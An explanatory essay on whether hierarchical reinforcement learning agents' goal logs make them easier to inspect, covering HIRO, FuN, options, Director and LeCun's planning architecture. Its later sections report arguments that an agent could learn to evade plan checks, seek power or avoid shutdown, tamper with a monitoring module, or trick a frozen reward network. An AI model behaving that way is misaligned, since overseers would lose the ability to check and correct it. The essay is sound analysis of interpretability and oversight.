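# Are hierarchical reinforcement learning agents easier to inspect than flat ones?

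## Flat agents, hierarchical agents and the records they leave

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

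A flat agent has a single policy that maps what it observes directly to its next basic action, such as a joystick press or a force at a joint. A hierarchical agent divides this work between two policies. The upper policy, called the manager, selects an intermediate goal every so many steps. The lower policy, called the worker, receives that goal and selects basic actions meant to reach it. These names are conventional and don't imply that either policy understands anything; in current systems both are usually neural networks. The task is the agent's overall aim, which the environment's reward encodes.

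Researchers originally developed hierarchical agents to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that break into parts, not to make behaviour easier to explain (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The split also makes the goal that passes from manager to worker explicit, so anyone running the agent can record it. It is an open question whether a reader can learn from the recorded goals why the agent acted as it did.

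### How a two-level agent runs

Picture a simulated robot that has to cross a building to reach a charging point. The manager reads the current state and puts out a goal. In HIRO, one of the systems that Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, cover in their long overview of the field, the goal is a displacement: the change in state that the worker should bring about. The worker takes in the state and the goal together. Its policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given state s and goal g, and researchers call a policy of this form goal-conditioned. After each action the worker collects a reward of its own, separate from the task reward:

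worker's reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here s + g is the target state the manager sets, s′ is the state that followed, and the bars measure the distance between them. If the robot stands at (2, 3) and the goal is (+4, 0), the target is (6, 3). A step east to (3, 3) leaves a distance of 3 and gives a reward of −3. A step west gives −5. The worker therefore learns to reduce this distance, regardless of the goal's purpose.

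After a fixed number of steps, the manager observes the current state and selects another goal. It learns from the task reward received while its last goal was active, so a goal is good if pursuing it earns task reward.

This separation of rewards goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which calls it reward hiding. A manager rewards the level below for following its instructions, whether or not the result serves the level above the manager. The scheme also hides information. The manager sets goals from a coarser description of the state than the worker has, so the worker may respond to details that are not part of any goal.

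Later systems loosened the first rule. FeUdal Networks (FuN), a deep-learning version from 2017, gives the worker the task reward as well as a reward for following goals. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the task reward may have carried rich information in the environments FuN's designers used. Adding the task reward makes the agent harder to inspect, because the worker can do fairly well on the task while mostly ignoring the goal.

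FuN and HIRO also define goals differently. HIRO's goals use the same variables as the observed state, so a goal for a robot's position can be read as a position. A FuN goal is latent. It is a list of numbers giving a direction in a feature space that the network learns, and those numbers have no built-in human meaning. The worker's reward depends on how closely recent changes in the features match that direction.

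### Target states and options

Many hierarchical agents use options instead of handing down a target. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines options as closed-loop policies for taking action over a period of time. A closed-loop policy keeps responding to the state as it runs, unlike a fixed sequence of moves. An option has three parts: a rule for which states it may start in, a policy for acting while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. Luo's course slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a squirrel storing food. The option may start when the squirrel has acorns in its cheek pouches. The policy is to carry them and find a nest, and the option ends when the acorns are in the nest.

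Usually, the upper policy selects an option, which controls every action until its stopping rule ends it, and then the upper policy selects again. Some agents reassess more often and drop an option midway when they expect a higher return from switching.

A target state specifies where the worker should end up but not how to get there, whereas an option specifies the behavior itself. The two ideas overlap, because any goal induces an option, which is to follow the worker's policy for that goal and stop on arrival or when time runs out. Their logs can still be very different. A log of target states gives some information about each target, but a log of options may hold only index numbers, such as "option 3, steps 40 to 65", and a reader has to watch option 3 run several times to learn what it does. Klissarov and colleagues list the forms an option's identifier can take, including a bare index,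 a learned vector, a target state, a piece of code or a phrase in plain language. They single out code and language as often interpretable.

The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea to planning research of the 1970s, which used macro-actions to shorten the search for a plan, and mentions work on discovering subgoals from 1990 onwards. Dayan and Hinton then built a hierarchy of managers that explored a simple maze more efficiently than standard flat Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state. The options framework followed in 1999. Between 2016 and 2018 researchers rebuilt both approaches with neural networks. FuN, HIRO and the Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which was developed independently at about the same time as HIRO, pass goals down the hierarchy. The option-critic instead learns options and their stopping rules directly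 from the task reward, with no separate reward for the lower level, although options learned in this way can shrink to a single step.

Klissarov and colleagues argue that a system is hierarchical because of its learning algorithm, not the layout of the agent, so a single network with goals encoded in its weights may qualify. This definition is reasonable for studying learning, but such an agent has no list of goals for an observer to read, so it is no easier to inspect than a flat one. The argument that hierarchical agents are easier to inspect therefore applies only to those with a manager whose output someone can log.

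### Three records of one run

Suppose the robot moves on a grid, the manager picks a goal every four steps, and a crate blocks part of the way. Here is an invented log of eight steps.

| Steps | Goal selected | States visited | Basic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | (4, 0), the doorway | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) | east, east, east, east |
| 5–8 | (4, 4), the charging point | (4, 1), (4, 2), (4, 2), (4, 2) | north, north, north, north |

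A hierarchical agent's log records the goals it selected, the states it visited and the basic actions it took. A flat agent that took the same path would leave the same record of states and actions, but no record of goals. The goals and states together, in time order, make up the goal-state trajectory.

The two columns that a flat agent leaves are already useful. Saulières describes a family of methods that summarise a policy by selecting sequences of states and actions, or the states where the choice of action was critical, and none of them requires a manager. An observer can even read subgoals into a flat agent's path afterwards. One early technique scores each state by how consistently it appears in successful runs and not in unsuccessful ones. Applied to many runs through this building, it would probably pick out the doorway.

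A subgoal found that way describes the path but played no part in producing it. The manager sets its goal before the worker acts, and the worker receives that goal as an input, so the goal column can include goals the robot failed to reach. In the second row, the goal is (4, 4) but the robot ends at (4, 2), so a reader can tell that something went wrong and roughly where. With only the states and actions, a reader would see a robot pushing north against an obstacle and would have to guess its destination.

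The goal column is also short. With a goal every ten steps, an episode of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 states and 1,000 actions but only 100 goals, which leave out whatever happened between them. Luo gives this reduction in size as the reason abstract descriptions are "(sometimes)" easier for people to understand, but also warns against over-abstraction.

The goals in the training data may not be the ones the manager selected, so an accurate record of them has to come from a log made while the agent was running. Manager and worker usually learn at the same time, so the same goal may lead the worker to act differently later in training. To keep old experience useful, HIRO replaces the stored goal with whichever one would now be most likely to produce the stored actions. Another common technique, hindsight experience replay, adds copies of a run in which the goal is replaced by a state the agent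 did reach, so that the agent can learn from a failed run how to reach that state. Both are sensible ways to train, but the altered entries no longer show that the agent missed its original goal.

### The claim that hierarchy helps interpretation

Klissarov and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning, alongside better exploration and easier transfer of skills to new tasks. They give the example of a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints are very hard to interpret, but a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easier to understand. People may be able to follow and correct the agent's decisions at that level, and they suggest that hierarchy "could provide an interpretable interface for AI alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

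The overview qualifies the claim from the start: "not all HRL algorithms produce interpretable behaviour". It also says much less about interpretability than about the other benefits. Its summary table marks what fifteen families of methods contribute to exploration, transfer and credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a reward), but has no column for interpretability. The supporting results it cites are mostly cases in which the learned structure looked sensible. In one, the option-critic's stopping rules picked out bottleneck states such as doorways. In another, Paul and colleagues (2019) divided the state space of simulated navigation tasks into ordered regions that made intuitive sense when plotted. These results show that people can recognise the structure, but leave open whether it explains any particular action.

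The overview comes closest to conceding this when it discusses methods that extract subgoals from recorded data. It says these methods offer "limited transparency into why particular states are chosen", or into how the subgoals steer the policy. The problem extends beyond these methods. A neural-network manager maps states to goals much as a flat agent maps states to actions. The goal it sets may explain the worker's next ten moves, but nothing in the log explains why the manager chose that goal.

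Saulières is more favorable in one respect, classifying hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", a category for policies whose form alone explains each decision. But only 12 of the survey's 20 works on hierarchical policies set out to make the policy interpretable, and several of those rely on people to supply symbols or phrases for the subtasks. In those cases, much of the clarity comes from the labels, though the hierarchy provides the subtasks to label. Whether explicit goals help without such labels depends on conditions that the general claim omits.

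### Legible, faithful, usable

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "interpretable" to mean several different properties. A record is legible if a person who took no part in training the agent can read it. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, rather than merely agreeing with the action. Usable transparency requires more than legibility, because a reader must be able to use the record to predict the agent's behaviour, diagnose a fault or stop the agent in time.

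In the grid robot example, a log can be easy to read and still give the wrong reason for a movement. If the doorway lay on the only route to the charging point throughout training, and the worker received the task reward as well as the reward for following goals, it could have learned to head for the charging point regardless of the manager's output. The first row of its log would still read "goal: doorway", followed by four steps east to the doorway. More logs from the same building would not reveal the error, because the goal and the behaviour would still match. A researcher could reveal it by giving the worker (0, 4) instead of (4, 0) and checking whether it turns north.

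Conversely, a latent goal in FuN may control the worker closely and mean nothing to a person looking at the numbers. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* already had an account of meaning that fits both cases. In it, the lower levels need not "understand" the tasks they receive, and after training a command's meaning is its effect on the choices of the level that receives it. On this view, a goal that doesn't affect the worker's choices has no meaning for the worker, even if a person can easily read it.

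A legible and faithful record may still not provide usable transparency. The goal "(4, 4), the charging point" may be easy to read and may really direct the robot, but it doesn't show whether the robot will go around a person standing at (4, 2) or straight into them. The worker's reward measures distance to the target, not the route taken.

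## Why explicit goals should help, and the conditions the argument needs

In a hierarchical agent, the goal sits between what the agent observes and what it does. The probability of action a in state s is therefore a sum over every goal the manager might select:

π(a | s) = Σ_g worker(a | s, g) × manager(g | s)

Suppose a hierarchical agent controls a robot at a junction. The manager selects the kitchen as the goal with probability 0.8 and the study with probability 0.2. The worker turns left with probability 0.9 when the goal is the kitchen and 0.1 when it is the study. The robot therefore turns left with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A flat agent could also turn left 74% of the time, but its network need not contain anything that corresponds to the two terms of the sum. The hierarchical agent's log records which goal was active on a given run, so a reader can tell whether a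 left turn was the worker's usual response to the kitchen goal or a rare error under the study goal.

The sum is exact for an agent that selects a fresh goal at every step. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) treats such agents, called mixture policies, as an extension of flat ones. It contrasts them with options, where the upper policy can also take account of what came before. Most managers keep a goal for more than one step. In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, Murphy (2026) defines the agent so that the manager selects a goal only when the last one is finished, and the agent copies the current goal forward at every other step. The weights in the sum then depend on the state at the last selection and on what has happened since. Keeping a goal helps someone inspecting the agent, since one goal can account for a whole run of actions.

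Everything the manager contributes to an action passes through the goal, which makes the goal a natural place to look for a reason. But the worker also observes the state directly, and nothing in the formula stops it from acting on the state alone. For a recorded goal to explain an action, four things have to be true:

- The goal drives the action, so the worker would have acted differently under a different goal.
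- The reader and the worker give the goal the same meaning.
- The worker reaches the goal.
- The record shows why the manager selected this goal and not another.

Designers can do a lot through training to make the worker pursue its assigned goals and to make those goals meaningful. But by default, an inspector can't see why the manager chose a goal, because the manager is itself a flat network and ordinary logs leave out the goals it rejected.

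### When the goal drives the action

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) to measure how far a goal drives behaviour. This is how much knowing the goal improves a prediction of the action when the state is already known. The calculation compares the policy under each goal with the agent's "habit", its average behaviour across all goals. At the junction the value is about 0.36 bits. If the worker instead turned left with probability 0.74 whatever the goal, the robot's overall behaviour would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero and the recorded goals would not help predict which way it turns.

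If the manager always selects the same goal in a given state, the mutual information there is zero, even for a worker that would follow any other goal perfectly. A researcher can't tell from logs whether the worker would follow a different goal in such states, and has to swap the goal to find out, as in the test of the grid robot.

Supplying the goal as an input doesn't ensure that the worker uses it. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies on recorded behaviour, labelling actions with goals taken from later in the same recording. They varied how far ahead these goals lay. At test time a perfect planner gave the policies subgoals at a fixed, short distance, so harder subgoals could not explain a drop in success. Policies trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, became much worse at reaching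 nearby goals if their training goals had been distant. The performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the training objective.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a policy's action shifts after a small change to the goal, compared with a small change to the state. With more distant training goals, both the cloned and the reinforcement-learning policies became less sensitive to the goal relative to the state. Mixing in unrelated states as goals had a similar effect. The measure is local, so it could miss a policy that ignores small changes to a goal but responds to large ones. That is less likely here because the policies' success at reaching nearby goals also dropped.

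Their explanation is that a distant goal carries little information about the next move. If a robot can pick up three objects in any of six orders and still end with the same arrangement, that arrangement barely narrows down which object comes first. More generally, they prove that when each action in the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, the information that a state k steps ahead carries about the present action, I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊ₖ | Sₜ), never increases as k grows.

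This conflicts with the brevity that makes goal logs attractive. A goal 100 steps away probably affects the worker's next action less than one ten steps away, and a worker that trains on such distant goals may learn to rely on the state instead. The experiments had no learned manager, so they are evidence only about the worker. They suggest a partial remedy, which is to train long-horizon policies to imitate how a short-horizon policy responds to small changes in the state. This training also made the policies more sensitive to the goal, and it improved performance across a suite of 16 environments, most of all in manipulation tasks with many possible combinations of steps.

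FuN uses the structure of its network to keep the worker from ignoring the manager's goals. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a worker that computes a row of numbers for each possible action. A separate linear map turns the manager's recent goals into a short vector, and multiplying each row by this vector gives the action's score. The map has no constant term. With one, training could have settled on the same vector for every goal, leaving the manager without influence. Even without a constant term, a worker could respond to every goal and still head somewhere else, and a manager that sends almost the same goal every time has little influence.

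The sum over goals can also collapse. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, options learned end to end from the task reward tend towards one of two trivial solutions. Either a single option does the whole task, or the upper policy changes option at every step. With a single option, the sum has one term and the agent is effectively flat. With constant switching, the goal column is as long as the action column, so it doesn't summarise the actions. Murphy describes the same extremes for goals and lists ways to avoid them, such as a minimum duration or a penalty for each new decision. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses options of fixed length, partly for this reason. A fixed length prevents switching at every step, but doesn't by itself stop the upper policy from selecting the same option throughout.

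### Renaming the goals

Suppose the goal does drive the action. A reader still has to know what it means, and training on the task reward alone leaves that open. Let σ be any one-to-one renaming of the goals, for instance one that swaps "kitchen" and "study" and leaves the rest alone. Apply it to both levels:

manager′(σ(g) | s) = manager(g | s)

worker′(a | s, σ(g)) = worker(a | s, g)

The new manager sends "study" wherever the old one sent "kitchen", and the new worker heads for the kitchen when it receives "study". Every term of the original sum reappears under another name, so the total is the same:

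Σ_g worker′(a | s, σ(g)) × manager′(σ(g) | s) = Σ_g worker(a | s, g) × manager(g | s) = π(a | s)

The two agents behave identically in every state and earn the same task reward, so training on that reward alone does not favor one naming over another. Each goal might correspond to a single room, but which goal stands for which room would depend on chance during training. When goals are vectors, even more encodings work equally well, because the manager can apply any reversible transformation to the goals as long as the worker undoes it.

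Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against training all of FuN at once, with the learning signal passing from the worker's actions back into the manager. They reasoned that this would make the goals meaningless, "just internal latent variables of the model".

If the worker is rewarded for reaching a target state, goals can no longer be renamed freely. Suppose the robot is at (3, 3), the kitchen is at (6, 3) and the study is at (0, 3), and the worker is trained with HIRO's reward, −‖s + g − s′‖. The goal (+3, 0) sets the kitchen as the target. A worker that is in the kitchen when its time runs out gets a reward of 0 for that step. In the renamed agent, the worker receives (+3, 0), goes to the study and ends up 6 units from its target, so its reward is −6. The renamed pair would still collect the full task reward, but the worker's own reward is much lower, so training discourages the renaming.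 The goal now means "three units east" both to a reader and in the worker's reward.

FuN's anchor is weaker. Its worker earns a reward for movement in the direction of recent goals:

r = (1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

Here s stands for the manager's learned features, not a position, and c is the number of steps the manager looks ahead, which was ten in the experiments. The cosine is 1 for movement exactly along the goal, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement the opposite way. The manager learns to favour directions that have brought more task reward than expected. A goal therefore comes to mean an advantageous direction over the next c steps, and a worker that mixed up two directions would lose reward. But if the features were reordered, and the entries of every goal reordered to match, all the cosines would stay the same. Training therefore ties goals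 to features, but it doesn't tie any particular feature to a place such as the kitchen. The worker also receives the task reward, so the tie between goals and features weakens as designers give less weight to following goals.

A goal code can be ideal for the worker but hard for a reader to interpret. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) defines a code Z as sufficient when I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, which means that, given the state and the code, the full goal G adds nothing to a prediction of the action. Any one-to-one renaming of a sufficient code is also sufficient. So is a code that names only the best next action in the current state and leaves out the destination. The paper also notes that, in navigation, a vector relative to the current state is often more efficient and robust than absolute coordinates. But the same vector refers to different places depending on the current state,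 so a reader can interpret the goal column only alongside the state column.

Murphy warns that, without extra constraints in training, learned vocabularies may also contain duplicate labels or labels for goals the agent can't reach. If labels are duplicated, a reader could take "goal 2" and "goal 7" for two different aims when the worker does the same thing for both.

### Arriving at a goal, and choosing it

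Even a goal that everyone understands describes only a target, and rewarding the worker for reaching it doesn't guarantee that it will. A goal that the robot failed to reach can still explain what it was attempting, if that is what the reader wants to know, but it is a poor prediction of where the robot will be ten steps later.

Logging whether an agent has reached its goal can also be hard. In Murphy's design, the agent decides for itself when a goal is finished. If it can't observe the whole environment, it relies on an internal estimate of whether it has met the goal, and it is penalized for stopping too soon. Training that estimate directly requires an independent sign of success, such as a label from the environment. A "goal met" entry would therefore record an estimate, and a robot with a faulty door sensor could log that it had reached the kitchen while it was still in the corridor.

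The choice of goal is the bigger gap. An ideal manager in Murphy's account selects the goal with the highest value, meaning the return the agent expects from pursuing it. Such an agent computes a value for every goal, so designers could log the values of the rejected goals (study 6.9, bedroom 2.0) alongside that of the chosen one (kitchen 7.1). In HIRO and FuN, the manager's network outputs a goal vector directly, without comparing a list of alternatives. For those agents, someone would have to construct the rejected options afterwards, for example by checking what value the agent assigns to other goals, if any part of it computes such values.

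Values would let a reader see how close the decision was, but each one combines everything the agent expects into a single number. Murphy distinguishes a value that counts reward only until the goal is finished from one that also includes later reward. Only the second differs between two actions that finish the same goal for the same immediate reward when one leaves the agent close to other valuable goals and the other leaves it trapped. Under this wider value, a manager might select the kitchen because of something in it or because it is next to the study, and a score of 7.1 is compatible with both reasons. Finding out which is right requires inspecting the manager's network.

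### Four rooms and two managers

An invented example illustrates these conditions with numbers. A household robot in a four-room building must collect a cup and a book and take them to the bedroom. Its manager selects a goal every 10 steps, so a 40-step episode has 4 goals. On a typical run, the robot visits the hall, the kitchen, the study and then the bedroom.

Suppose first that the designers trained both levels on the task reward alone, with the numbers 1 to 4 as goals. The numbers can be matched to the rooms in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and all 24 versions of the agent behave identically. The log of the same run could read 1, 2, 3, 4, or 3, 1, 4, 2, or any other order. A reader can work out which number means which room by watching where the robot goes after each one, but is then using the movements to interpret the goals. If each goal is instead a position, and the worker is rewarded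 for reaching it, only one of the 24 matchings fits, and anyone with a floor plan can follow the log.

Suppose this well-anchored worker is paired with one of two managers. For the second goal, manager A picks the room that contains the cup, and manager B picks the room that contains the refrigerator. In 95% of layouts, both the cup and the refrigerator are in the kitchen, so the two robots leave identical records of goals, states and actions. In the other 5%, the cup is in the study, and B's robot goes to the kitchen and doesn't find it.

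| Layout | Second goal, manager A | Second goal, manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and refrigerator in the kitchen (95% of layouts) | kitchen | kitchen |
| Cup in the study, refrigerator in the kitchen (5% of layouts) | study | kitchen |
| Cup in the kitchen, refrigerator in the study (only if a researcher moves it) | kitchen | study |

If layouts vary at random, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 runs will separate the managers. A reader would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. If all the tests take place in a building where the cup is always in the kitchen, no number of runs will separate them.

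Logging the value each manager gives every room might not tell the managers apart, because both could rate the kitchen highest by the same margin. Overwriting the goal doesn't distinguish them either. If a researcher changes "kitchen" to "study" and the robot goes to the study, the researcher learns that the goal drives the worker, but both robots have the same worker and would pass. The researcher has to change what the manager observes. Moving only the cup to the study changes A's goal but not B's. Moving only the refrigerator then shows whether B was following it or selecting the kitchen every time. This method can separate only the reasons that someone has thought to test. The same limit applies to formal tests of faithfulness for reasoning stated in words.

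The goals don't show the worker's route, even when the researcher knows the manager's reason for choosing them. Suppose the target in the kitchen is three squares east and three squares north of the robot. There are 20 shortest routes, each six moves long, and if the worker's reward counts distance in grid moves, all 20 earn the same reward. Nine of them cross the square two east and one north of the robot, where there is a vase. The goal column shows "kitchen" whether or not the robot knocks the vase over. The states might show the accident, but only afterwards, and only if the agent's description of the state includes the vase.

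### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A more ambitious use of explicit goals is to examine what an agent is about to do and stop it if necessary. One prominent form of this argument concerns an architecture that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed in 2022. (He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to the author note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).)

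Dawid and LeCun (2023) summarise the design in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a learned network called the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Designers hard-wire one part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, to represent basic needs such as avoiding pain or hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

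In LeCun's proposed design, the world model has several levels. An upper level plans in coarse steps over a long period. Its abstract "actions" are conditions that the lower level's predicted states must satisfy, much like the goals a manager gives a worker. LeCun did not present a finished system, and he left open how the agent would learn to divide a task into subgoals. *VJEPA* (2026) describes planners that researchers have since built on related ideas.

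This design has an advantage for inspection over a manager that only outputs a goal. Before acting, the planner generates candidate plans, predicts where each would lead and assigns a cost to the result. Designers could log all of this, including the predictions and costs for discarded plans. The log would then contain at least part of the reason for the choice, namely that the agent predicted a lower cost for the chosen plan than for the others.

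*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022) argues that interpretability would become much easier if the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society followed LeCun's design, because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only makes predictions. People could check a plan for catastrophic world states and block it before the agent carries it out. To do this, they would need to understand the world model's internal states, which Vendrov thinks is feasible by tracing the small circuits inside the network. Vendrov acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them, but judges that the relatively transparent structure still gives the defender a big advantage.

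For the robot in the four-room building, such a check would cover the predicted states on the way to the kitchen, including one in which the vase is broken. A check on goals would miss the broken vase, since nobody objects to the goal of reaching the kitchen. But checking predicted states catches it only if the world model represents the vase. In Vendrov's summary, LeCun's world model predicts high-level features of the future and can't regenerate the whole scene. Planning therefore takes less computation, but any detail the model has learned to drop is missing from the plan that people check.

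LeCun's planner carries out only the first action or first few actions of each plan, then plans again from the new state. Approving one plan covers very little of what the agent does next, so each new plan has to be checked. Designers may also want to save computation by training a policy network to imitate the planner's output, an option Vendrov mentions. When that network acts on its own, the agent is flat again and has no plan to check.

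Vendrov does not expect the architecture alone to make an agent safe. Most properties that matter for safety would emerge from interactions between simple built-in drives and a very capable world model, so they would be hard to predict. Outcomes would depend heavily on how much power the people deploying the agent give it, how long they let it plan and how well they check its plans. Vendrov expects these precautions to cost more as capabilities increase, citing a rule of thumb from computing that each extra nine of reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the cost by ten.

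### Objections to the plan check

Several commenters on Vendrov's post doubted that anyone could read the world model. One called it "a big old pile of vectors" produced by training, with a cost function attached. This commenter accepted that it may contain concepts people could recognise, but said the same of any current neural network. Another said that interpretability looks extraordinarily hard or impossible in this approach, and would be even worse in others. Someone replied that explicit planning still has an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, because it supplies a clear causal explanation that the agent acted to bring about a particular low-cost state it had predicted. They argued that decoding that state might be hard, but would be much easier than working out an agent's aim from the activity of a policy network.

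The sides disagree less than they seem to, since even the starkest comment ranks this design above the alternatives. Much of the disagreement is over whether it would be easy enough to inspect. The renaming argument helps to locate the difficulty, which is that planning supplies a reason for the choice, but in the world model's own code. Prediction ties that code to observations, since a predicted state has to match what the agent later perceives. As with FuN's features, that doesn't make the code readable to a person.

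Vendrov also raised, but did not resolve, the worry that the modules may not keep their separate roles through training. If designers train everything together, the world model or the configurator could start to learn policies of its own, which would undermine both interpretability and the plan check. As the discussion brought out, LeCun never says that the whole system should train end to end. But the configurator has to learn how to adjust all the other modules, which suggests that the modules would adapt to one another at some stage. Dawid and LeCun list it as an advantage that every module is differentiable, meaning that a learning signal can pass from one module into the next, but this could also blur the boundaries between modules. Once the cost helps to train the world model, the model's predictions are no longer trained only for accuracy, and a vector that a reader takes for a forecast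 may also be steering the actor.

Commenters disagreed about how likely a module is to turn into an optimiser with an objective of its own. One said that training the modules separately would help, because people could then reason about each one from how it was trained, and the part labelled "world model" might really model the world. Another was more hopeful and said that designers can tailor a world model's structure so narrowly to prediction that it remains a world model. Someone else argued that when a system is already an optimiser, its parts are under little pressure to become optimisers too. The reply was that each module has to optimise something to do its job. None of these comments rests on an experiment, and LeCun's full architecture did not exist to be tested.

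Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects on other grounds. An explicit plan can still serve bad aims, and the aims come from the intrinsic cost, which LeCun's proposal sketches in a few phrases. Some of the suggested terms work against human control. If a low battery counts as a cost and people might decline to recharge the robot, plans that secure a power supply without their permission will score well. Pain and curiosity lead to similar results. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms wouldn't solve the problem, because many other aims also give an agent reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown.

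The proposal also includes terms meant to produce kindness, such as a lower cost when nearby people are joyful. In one way of building them that Byrnes works through, people score video frames for whether humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and designers train a network on the scores and freeze it inside the cost module. A plan to strap people into beds on endless morphine could then get a very low cost, because the delirious patients would keep thanking the machine. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both problems worse, because its search for the lowest cost favors plans whose cost is wrongly scored as low.

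A readable plan would help in the morphine case, because anyone who saw the predicted states would stop it. It would help less when the plan looks harmless. In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent makes films with strange textures that happen to trick the frozen network into giving very high scores. A checker might well approve that plan, and the danger begins only when people want to switch the film off. People also couldn't keep up with an agent that replans constantly, so software would have to do much of the checking. An automatic checker would have to recognise disasters it had never seen, which is the same generalisation problem in another module. Byrnes says the architecture could still lead to a controllable AI if someone first solves this problem.

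A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding a module called the Altruism Controller, which would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from terms for other people's welfare and how much from terms for power, resources or interest. The expected mix would vary with the level of planning. For example, saving energy might normally dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, but not when it plans its day. If the self-serving share were unusually large for the context, the system would replan at a higher level or reconfigure the actor. These statistics would come closer than a log of goals to recording why the agent preferred a plan. The reply acknowledges that the module could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

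The reply also suggests further checkers, each trained to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science or epistemology. A comment beneath it objected that this was too vague to program, and that the commenter wouldn't know what code to write even if only one person's opinion mattered. It is easier to see how to program the statistics on motives, because LeCun's design combines its costs as a weighted sum and software can add up each term's share. But someone still has to decide which terms count as concern for other people, and in the morphine plan the kindness terms give the highest scores.

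## Demonstrations with learned goals decoded into pictures

A latent goal is a list of numbers that people can't read, but a decoder can turn it into an image. The best-known agent with goals of this kind is Director, which Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) presented in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Director learns from screen or camera images and sets its own goals, without a list of places or subtasks from its designers. Some planners from 2026 produce their goals quite differently, but Director is still a good example of the uses and limits of goal pictures.

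### How Director works

Director's world model compresses everything the agent has observed so far into a state, a vector of 1,024 numbers. From a state and an action, it predicts the next state and the reward. It also has a decoder, which redraws the current image from the state. The world model learns partly from the errors in these redrawn images, which favours states that contain whatever the image shows. The manager and the worker then learn from sequences of states that the world model predicts without drawing images.

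A manager that had to set 1,024 numbers would face a very hard choice. Director therefore has a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a state into a short code and expands the code back into a state. The code has eight variables with eight possible values each. That makes 8⁸ = 16,777,216 codes, or 24 bits per goal. Every eight steps, the agent sets a new goal:

1. The manager reads the current state and selects a code.
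2. The autoencoder expands the code into a goal vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The worker uses this vector and the latest state to select each basic action until the next goal arrives.

To show a goal to a person, the researchers use the world model's decoder to turn the goal vector into an image, which the worker never receives.

The autoencoder learns from states the agent has visited, so its goal vectors tend to resemble real situations. When Hafner and colleagues removed the autoencoder and let the manager set all 1,024 numbers in the goal vector, the agent still did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards. Its decoded goals were also uninterpretable, so an agent can perform well without goals that people can understand as pictures.

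The worker's reward measures how similar the new state is to the goal:

worker's reward = (g / m) · (s′ / m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s′‖

Here g is the goal vector and s′ is the state that followed. The reward is 1 when the two are identical and 0.5 when s′ points in the same direction as g but is half as long, so the worker has to match both direction and length. In the standard version, the worker receives no task reward, so it can't learn to pursue the task directly as FuN's worker can. A variant of Director that added the task reward at half weight matched DreamerV2, a strong flat agent, on standard benchmarks.

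The manager learns from the task reward and a novelty bonus. The bonus is the autoencoder's squared error in reconstructing the state the agent has reached. This error is larger for unfamiliar states, so the bonus steers the agent towards places it has rarely visited. Director scales the two returns to a comparable size and adds them with weights of 1.0 for the task and 0.1 for novelty.

Director succeeded on tasks that flat agents failed. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant had to cross a maze using a first-person camera and joint sensors. It earned a reward only while touching a target object. Director learned all four mazes, while DreamerV2, a flat agent, learned only the smallest.

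### What the goal pictures showed

In the medium-sized ant maze, the first pictures showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze. Once the robot reached it, they showed the reward object and then the brown wall behind it, which drew the robot onto the object. In the largest maze, the manager steered the robot with goals showing a series of differently coloured walls, according to a Google Research post with the same title as the paper, *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, 2022).

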